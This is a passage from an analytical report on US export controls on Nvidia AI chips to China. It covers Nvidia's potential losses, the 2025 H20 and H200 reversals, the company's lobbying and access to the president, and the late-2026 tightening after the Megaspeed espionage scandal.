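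If Nvidia had already made the chips and could not sell them to anyone, it would lose the full $3 billion rather than $2.1 billion, because it would already have spent the $9,000 on each one. The H20 charge was a loss of this kind. Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and had little use for the stock when that market closed. Other Nvidia chips were in short supply, but customers who wanted a Blackwell would not necessarily take an H20 instead. Sudden controls therefore cost a company more than controls it can plan for, and much of the extra cost comes only once.

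The example also depends on the premium. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, cited a $2.8 million chip markup to explain why some buyers would risk evading restrictions. At a 70% premium, Nvidia would lose as much in the example as if the chips had gone unsold. However, middlemen who resell chips to China probably keep most of any markup, so they have more to lose from strict enforcement than one would guess from Nvidia's margin.

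A tariff also made licensed sales less attractive. The H200s had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). If Nvidia paid a quarter of the price in tariff, a Chinese customer would have to pay over a third more than other buyers for Nvidia to earn more from the sale. Selling to China on those terms makes sense mainly for chips that other customers do not want.

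### Would the November 2026 rule reduce Nvidia's revenue?

Nvidia made the scarcity argument to its investors in November 2026. On the 16th, BIS issued a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of compute. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied on the 17th that the backlog of orders meant there would be no effect on total revenue. Her own words, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, were more cautious. She expected performance to "remain strong", with "demand far exceeding supply".

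Jefferies' estimate is large in dollars but fairly small relative to Nvidia's expected revenue. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027 and growth of about 75% in the following fiscal year. Those forecasts imply revenue of more than $600 billion in that fiscal year, so $62 billion would be roughly a tenth of it at most. The effect on profit depends on whether Nvidia could sell the chips to other buyers. At a 70% margin, losing the sales outright would cost it $31 billion to $43 billion in gross profit. If other customers bought every chip for 5% less than the Chinese-linked buyers would have paid, the cost would be $2 billion to $3 billion.

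Several facts support Kress. Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75% the day after BIS issued the rule. Earlier, between April and October 2025, its quarterly H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion to almost nothing, while total revenue rose by about $13 billion. Huang said in Nvidia's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). These facts don't prove that giving up the Chinese sales cost Nvidia nothing, because revenue might have risen even faster with them.

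Better evidence comes from March 2026, when shipments of H200s to China had stalled. Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin hardware, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finviz's *Nvidia Abandons China-Bound Chips To Fast-Track Vera Rubin*. The scarcity argument requires this substitution. Nvidia still took some loss, booking a $0.4 billion charge on surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of that fiscal year.

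The argument is weaker if something other than chips is holding customers back. On the November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia's management listed power, financing, memory and manufacturing capacity among the constraints on growth. A data centre without enough electricity cannot use chips freed up when a Malaysian customer loses its licence. Kress also had an incentive to reassure investors. Even so, as long as the backlog lasts, Nvidia's loss is likely to be well below Jefferies' range.

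A small loss can justify a large lobbying campaign. Even the $150 million in the example is thirty times the $5 million that a senator accused Nvidia of spending to defeat one bill in 2025.

### The customers Nvidia might lose for good

Huang's main objection to the controls concerns their long-term effects. He argued in November 2025 that America must win the support of every developer, including those in China. By this reasoning, Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips buy Chinese ones instead. Their suppliers use the income to improve their products, and programmers adapt their software to the new hardware. Switching back is then expensive, and the Chinese suppliers can start to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, equal to more than a fifth of Nvidia's annual revenue at the time.

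In the worked example, this could outweigh the savings from scarcity. Suppose the shortage ends, and a customer that Nvidia lost during the ban would otherwise have bought 100,000 chips a year for five years. At $2.1 billion of profit a year, Nvidia loses $10.5 billion, seventy times the $0.15 billion it lost in the year of the ban. Even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the customer would have stayed, the expected loss would be about $1 billion. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to fight controls that barely affect its current revenue.

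Chinese companies have taken the first step in Huang's argument. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Tencent considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers after the November 2026 rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, which Mint's *China's AI race* converts to $4.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance were also redirecting money. Shares in the Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame rose 20% after the Reuters report.

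The money may not create a strong rival soon, because Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." Nvidia also kept more of the Chinese market under earlier controls than Huang suggested. He said in 2025 that its share had fallen from 95% to zero, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit*.

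The bigger problem for Huang's argument is that Beijing wanted to replace Nvidia even when Washington allowed sales. Large H20 orders did not follow the July 2025 approval. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong in late 2026 because the Chinese government had not let them into the mainland. American controls may have persuaded Beijing that relying on Nvidia was dangerous, but even if so, lifting them might not restore its trust. Nvidia probably does lose some future customers because of the controls, but it would have lost many of them anyway, and licences for older chips would win back only some of the rest.

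### Which companies benefit from the controls?

When supply is short, a ban on selling to China leaves more chips for everyone else. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, backed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, the bill would have protected the two companies' access to hardware. Their interest was in getting priority, which does not mean they wanted China to have no chips.

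Nvidia opposed the bill partly by saying that the company would never deprive American customers of chips. This is hard to reconcile with the scarcity argument. If every chip sold to China means one fewer for an American buyer, Microsoft and Amazon have a real complaint about the exports, but the controls cost Nvidia little. If American buyers lose nothing, their complaint fails and the controls cost Nvidia much more. The answer may have varied by chip, because a factory line making older Hopper chips can't always fully replace one making Blackwells.

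Some AI developers support the controls too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which Huang called "lunacy". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and in November 2025 it agreed to use a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia hardware. Restrictions on Chinese buyers therefore help it commercially by slowing its competitors and easing the shortage of a product it needs. Amodei may well believe the security argument regardless, and the commercial benefit does not make that argument wrong. But the agreement between his beliefs and his company's interests matters for how long the controls last.

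The November 2026 rule gave American companies a further advantage. It required licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted recipients headquartered in the United States if they met reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

Nvidia can send a chip to a different customer, but a South-East Asian data-centre company that built its business around Chinese tenants may have no other tenants and no other source of comparable chips. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and Udinmwen quoted one response that this "will definitely hurt business". In December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told local partners of a temporary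 suspension of shipments.

Their governments have reason to care. Malaysia has announced 61 data-centre projects since 2023, and digital infrastructure made up about two-thirds of the foreign investment that Thailand approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*. Not all of these projects depend on Chinese customers. But somewhat like Iraq's neighbours in the 1990s, these countries earn money by serving the target of restrictions while another government wants them to stop.

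Oil sanctions had few organised supporters in the enforcing countries apart from oil producers, because an embargo raises fuel prices for everyone else. A ban on chip exports, by contrast, leaves more chips for domestic customers, so the largest American buyers have a financial reason to defend the controls. Unlike drivers, they are also few enough to organise. The politics of chip controls are therefore more balanced than one would expect from Nvidia's size alone.

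### If chips stopped being scarce

The controls would cost Nvidia much more once the shortage ended. In the worked example, the loss would rise from $0.15 billion towards $2.1 billion as other buyers disappeared. Even if Nvidia lacked another buyer for only one chip in ten, the loss would be $0.36 billion, assuming those chips would have earned the 5% premium in China.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers could make the loss worse. These commitments, for supplies and manufacturing capacity, reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If demand fell, Nvidia would still owe much of that money, so each lost sale would cost it closer to the chip's full price than to its margin, as happened with the H20. Jefferies also counted $164.5 billion of Nvidia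 lease guarantees and promises to support cloud companies' capacity. If a slump bankrupted some of those companies, Nvidia would owe more just as it needed new buyers.

In a glut, the companies that now favour controls would have less reason to defend them. Microsoft and Amazon would no longer compete with Chinese buyers for chips, and a cloud company with empty data centres might even want Chinese tenants. AI developers would still want to hold back their Chinese competitors, so they would probably be the most reliable commercial supporters of controls. The licensing terms would also be easier to meet. The January 2026 rule allowed H200 exports only if they did not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and almost any export would satisfy that condition.

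Chip controls are more likely to weaken when chips are plentiful, unlike oil sanctions, which weakened in 2026 when oil was scarce. Nobody knows how soon that might happen. According to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*, Nvidia had supply agreements running to the end of the decade, but its shares had fallen partly because investors feared that AI spending was about to slow.

A worldwide slump would probably reduce Chinese demand too, shrinking the forbidden market. Early signs of this appeared in late 2026, when Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The commercial pressure on Washington would be greatest if American companies cut their orders while Chinese companies still wanted to buy.

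## Did lobbying cause the 2025 reversal on chip sales to China?

Nvidia's lobbying probably contributed to the reversal, but the amount it spent explains little. Jensen Huang's direct access to President Trump explains more, particularly for the H200 decision of December 2025. The July decision to allow H20 sales owed at least as much to a trade truce with China, which had been withholding rare earths that American manufacturers needed.

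### From the H20 restriction to the H200 approval

In April 2025, the Trump administration was still tightening the controls. It told Nvidia that H20 exports needed a licence because the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". It later said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

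The US and China were then in a trade war. China had retaliated against Trump's tariffs by stopping exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers, electronics companies and arms manufacturers need. China produces about 90% of the world's supply, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). By late May, the US had blocked sales of chip design software and aircraft parts to China. After talks in Geneva in May and London in June, the US lifted several of these new controls in return for more rare earths.

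Huang met Trump in early July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license H20 sales. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Trump's negotiators had insisted throughout the talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. The day after Nvidia's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", despite his earlier denials.

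On August 11, Trump said the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for allowing them. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). The administration never wrote the arrangement into a rule, and Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025) reported that it never materialised. Beijing meanwhile told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns.

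Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chip. Trump had suggested in August he might allow a weakened Blackwell for a 30% to 50% cut. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked the idea before Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. The sale was still blocked in November, when Bessent said Blackwells might go to China in 12 or 24 months, once Nvidia had several better chips.

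That autumn, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Bloomberg's *White House urges Congress to block bill curbing Nvidia's China chip sales* (2025) reported that the White House's legislative office had urged members to reject it. On 3 December, Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators. Lawmakers left the bill out of that year's defence legislation, a decision Huang called "wise", according to The Straits Times.

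On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25%. This was a bigger change than the July decision, which lifted a restriction on the H20 imposed only in April. The H200 ban dated from the Biden years, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Blackwell and Rubin chips could still not be sold to China.

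### What the January 2026 rule allowed

On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips. It set out the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip had to fall below fixed limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. It also had to be on sale in the United States already, which ruled out any new chip that Nvidia might design for China. The exporter had to certify that:

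- shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- an independent American laboratory would check the chips' performance in the United States before export;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

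Under the volume cap, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for American use, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count appears to include past sales, so the cap would have been fairly loose for an older chip that American customers had already bought in bulk.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country first to qualify, and the government could charge a tariff when they did. Trump imposed that 25% tariff by proclamation the day before the rule took effect (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). He exempted chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses. He also ruled out drawback, the tariff refund that importers can often claim on goods they re-export. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports,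 so the import tariff probably had a firmer legal basis than the August arrangement.

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to congressional data in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 of these, split between Nvidia and AMD chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

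None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A source told Reuters that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (*US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*). *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (FDD, 2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments" relative to the licences. Although Nvidia had won US permission to sell the chips, its customers still needed Beijing's approval.

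### How much did Nvidia spend?

Nvidia's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Most of the increase came in 2025, since the company spent $640,000 in 2024. It reported another $4.69 million in the first three quarters of 2026, according to data from the watchdog OpenSecrets that Kwon reported for the Korean news site Newspim.

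Other technology companies spent far more. In the table, Amazon's 2025 figure and the lower of the two totals for Alphabet come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The figures for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) come from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The other 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and the other 2026 figures come from Kwon.

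| Organisation | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $19.0 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | $14.3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $4.7 million |
| SIA | $1.8 million | $0.45 million (first quarter only) |

These totals cover everything an organisation lobbies on. Meta and Alphabet lobby on issues such as children's online safety and state AI laws, so the table doesn't show how much either spent on chip exports, if anything.

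Nvidia also lobbied through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sits on the SIA's board and helped direct its lobbying, CBS News reported. The SIA spent more on lobbying in 2025 than in any previous year. A former SIA official, speaking anonymously, told CBS News that people grew frustrated with the association because it "would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". According to the official, Nvidia overruled statements that acknowledged national security concerns. An Nvidia spokesperson described Teter's approach as "respectful back-and-forth".

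Counts of Nvidia's lobbyists vary. CBS News counted 34 "on its payroll" in 2025, up from four in 2022. OpenSecrets data show 31 in 2025 and 34 in 2026, up from seven in 2024. But in its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) named only five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had previously worked in government. Legis1, a lobbying database, also counted five in-house lobbyists in 2025 and named three outside firms. Outside firms file separately and name their own staff, so most of the 31 or 34 must have been employed by those firms rather than by Nvidia, and many probably had other clients.

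The timing of Nvidia's spending also makes lobbying a weak explanation for the July reversal. Nvidia spent close to $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months To Lobby*, but the government still restricted the H20 nine days after the quarter ended. By the end of June, Nvidia had spent $1.6 million, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, which was less than a third of its total for 2025. Its most expensive quarter, at $1.9 million, began in July and mostly followed the reversal. The later spending could have helped with the H200 and the GAIN AI Act.

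The fight over the GAIN AI Act is a better test because large companies took opposite sides. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill and Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon lost, even though their combined lobbying budgets for 2025 were more than five times Nvidia's. They may have lost partly because they spent so little of those budgets on the bill. But Nvidia also had help from the White House, which was lobbying Congress to reject the bill.

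### Could the reversal have happened without Nvidia?

China's control of rare earths is the strongest alternative explanation for the July decision. Bessent acknowledged the trade: "They had things we wanted, we had things they wanted." Washington also lifted controls on chip design software and aircraft parts at about the same time. Nvidia's lobbying for H20 sales can't explain those changes, so the H20 decision looks like part of a larger exchange.

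Bessent had a reason to call the reversal a bargain afterward, because that sounds better than a retreat. It is also odd that China would demand the H20 as a concession and then discourage its companies from buying it, though some analysts thought Beijing was holding out for a better chip. Washington may instead have offered the H20 because Nvidia wanted to sell it, and also counted it as a concession to China.

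Rare earths explain the December decision less well. Trump and Xi had already made a deal over them at their October meeting. China paused new export controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule restricting affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, Telegraph India reported. Trump approved H200 sales to China more than five weeks later without announcing a further Chinese concession. Aaron Bartnick, a technology and security official in the Biden White House, said the United States didn't seem to have got "much of consequence in return".

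The wider truce could still have influenced Trump. China's pause was temporary and its earlier restrictions on seven rare earths remained in force, so Trump had reason to keep relations friendly even after he had a deal. He said Xi had "responded positively" to the H200 decision. This would help explain why Trump wanted to offer China something in December, but not why he chose an Nvidia chip that Beijing might refuse.

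Government revenue did not cause the July decision, because Trump announced the 15% share four weeks later. The sums were also small. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had estimated that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter, so the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million a quarter. That is at most $3 billion a year, against federal spending of about $7 trillion. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher quoted by Gordon, considered the payment an add-on to the trade deal.

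Revenue may have mattered more in December, when Trump announced the payment and the approval together. Even then, its main value was probably political. It let Trump present the sales as a benefit to taxpayers, which made them easier to defend.

Officials also argued that sales would hold back China's own chip industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent worried that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would spread Chinese standards abroad.

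This belief fits the choice of the H200 better than the other explanations do. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that White House officials had concluded that China's refusal of the H20 helped Huawei, which no longer had to compete with it, so they looked for a chip good enough for China to accept. Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, saw the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead in AI. A government that was only bargaining for rare earths would have had less reason to improve an offer that China had turned down.

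But the belief is not fully separate from the lobbying, because Huang had been making the same argument. He called the chip controls a "failure" that had strengthened Huawei. On 3 December, he told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Five days later, Trump allowed sales to China of a chip that Nvidia had not degraded. A former Commerce official told CBS News that people inside the department credited Nvidia's efforts with shifting thinking there away from national security and towards the company's success.

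Some officials may have held these views already. In May 2025, the administration dropped Biden-era limits on chip exports to many other countries, so it favoured spreading American technology before it applied the idea to China. Nvidia could have succeeded by telling officials what they were inclined to believe. If so, its lobbying had more influence on which chip was sold and when than on the general direction of policy.

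### What access to the president explains

Spending figures leave out much of Nvidia's contact with the government. American law requires a company to name an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the employee's time working for it. Nvidia did not list Huang or Teter in its early 2026 filing. It reported lobbying the Commerce Department, Congress and several bodies that advise the president, but not the White House Office, where the president's closest staff work.

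Huang had unusually direct contact with Trump, of a kind that companies could not get merely by spending more on lobbyists. He and Trump personally settled the government's share of H20 revenue. In both July and December, Trump eased the controls within days of meeting Huang. Reuters reported that Huang was not on the initial list for Trump's May 2026 trip to Beijing, but that Trump invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way.

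Access also explains how Nvidia could succeed while most of Washington disagreed with it. In January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Huang had not even won over all the Republican senators he went to see in December. John Kennedy skipped the meeting and told reporters that he did not consider Huang an objective source. But BIS can change its licensing policy without a vote in Congress, so Huang needed to persuade far fewer people.

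Teter had similar access at a lower level. Two people told CBS News that he sometimes called Lutnick and Kessler several times a day. According to a congressional summary of Teter's testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia sought comments from Alibaba and ByteDance, and at Kessler's request Teter passed them on in a call with government agencies. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result. Its spokesperson said agencies had long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants.

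A meeting between Huang and Trump shortly before an announcement is weak evidence by itself that Huang changed Trump's mind, because a chief executive will naturally seek a meeting when a decision is close. Huang was also at the White House with Trump on 30 April 2025, three weeks after the H20 restriction, yet Nvidia got no relief until July. By then, American and Chinese negotiators had met twice. The refusal to allow sales of the B30A is further evidence that access was not enough when senior officials objected strongly.

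The July decision to relax the H20 restriction might have happened without Huang, since the trade talks gave Washington its own reason to do it. His influence is more plausible in December, when Trump had settled the immediate dispute over rare earths and Nvidia was pressing for permission to sell China a better chip. Even then, his case depended on officials who already wanted to compete with Huawei.

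### Fatigue or a change of policy?

The countries that followed the United States and Britain in sanctioning Iraq weakened first, while those two kept the sanctions for more than ten years before proposing narrower ones. But the United States led the chip controls and was the first to relax them. It agreed to license H20s 33 months after the first controls and approved the H200 after 38 months.

The difference probably reflects who lost business. Iraq's neighbours lost more trade than American companies did. The most valuable AI chips, however, come from American companies, so the pressure to allow sales falls on the US government, which leads the restrictions. Also, no ally could veto the H200 rule.

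The 2025 reversal does resemble enforcement fatigue in some ways. China's rare-earth restrictions made the trade war costly for American manufacturers, and Washington relaxed controls to end that pressure. Some White House officials also thought the chip restrictions had largely failed, because Chinese companies had produced strong AI models and Huawei had made rapid progress. Both are common reasons for enforcers to tire. In return, the United States got no limits on China's military or its AI, which were the original concerns.

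The H200 decision was mainly a change of policy. Washington had stopped enforcing the rules on Turkey's oil trade with Iraq while leaving them in place, but this time the president announced the change himself and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule. In a BIS statement, Kessler defended the change by arguing that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration had adopted a different view of what served American security. It still kept the ban on Blackwells. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* noted that on the day of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised their disruption of a ring smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

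The July decision is closer to fatigue, because the administration bargained away an H20 restriction that it had justified on security grounds in April. But three months is too short for officials to tire of enforcing it, and Bessent's remarks suggest that they had come to treat it as something to trade.

The cause of the reversal affects how long controls last. If Washington had grown tired of enforcing them, its commitment would probably have kept declining. A policy change made by a few officials is easier to reverse, particularly when Congress still supports the controls.

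## Why were chip controls tightened again in late 2026?

A scandal over suspected Chinese espionage prompted much of the tightening, although parts of Congress and the administration had wanted it for months. Within five weeks, BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad, Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China, and congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act.

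### From the Megaspeed report to the defence bill

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. The company already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Beijing denies that the former executive worked for it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that NPR said it could not independently verify the claims.

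Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, when the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, which they did on 23 November. Nvidia said senior US officials had assured it that his return posed no risk to national security.

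The executive branch and Nvidia made their main policy changes during those 11 days. BIS released its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November. The next day, Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods.

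The scandal also drew attention to sales the administration had approved. On 7 November, the New York Times reported that Commerce had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Congressional records released on 19 November showed large approvals for Tencent and Alibaba, both by then on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Lawmakers could therefore attack the administration's licences as well as the alleged smuggling.

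On 1 December, Huang answered lawmakers' questions in private for nearly 12 hours. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, but he accepted that some of the chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three chip bills to the defence act.

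### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. An October 2023 BIS rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether renting counted, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the broader Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, and it did not replace it for 18 months.

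Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number of chips, citing TechCrunch.

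An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites that share work. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator later rents too many of them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers had 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

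These terms are less strict than they may seem, because companies can apply to exceed the threshold. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), provides for case-by-case review of applications. BIS used the same standard when it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A regulator could struggle to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a language model.

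The provision on foreign governments could be much tougher. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. American law also provided for penalties over Iraq, but Washington waived them for Turkey. The threat would make a South-East Asian government follow the rules only if that government expected Washington to carry it out.

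The law firm WilmerHale also noted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a data-centre company could challenge the rule in court by citing BIS's earlier positions. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

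BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered renting. If so, it failed to enforce its own restriction for three years while the business grew, which would be strong evidence of weak commitment. If the earlier advice was correct, the renting was lawful and the delay was in writing a rule against it.

### Why the Megaspeed listing changed little

American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to a government statement described in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The government added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia's internal listing. If Nvidia had kept to its own list, its direct sales to Megaspeed had already stopped before the government banned them.

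Commerce's conduct in between is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over in late 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had given him permission to speak to the investigators. The investigators told Teter that sharing details of an open case would be "highly unusual", according to a committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Handing a case to criminal prosecutors can also mean that the government is taking it more seriously, so the transfer alone doesn't show that Commerce had lost interest.

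The gap in other listings is more suggestive of Washington tiring of enforcement. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). But Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce that same month, so Washington may have paused new listings to protect the truce rather than because it was tired of enforcement.

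In its listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the listing would have no effect because it did not invoke the provision that extends American controls to goods made abroad. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) notes that foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed unless another American rule covered them. The new data-centre rule may close much of this gap, since it requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the seven companies are.

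### The split between Treasury and Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the data-centre rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

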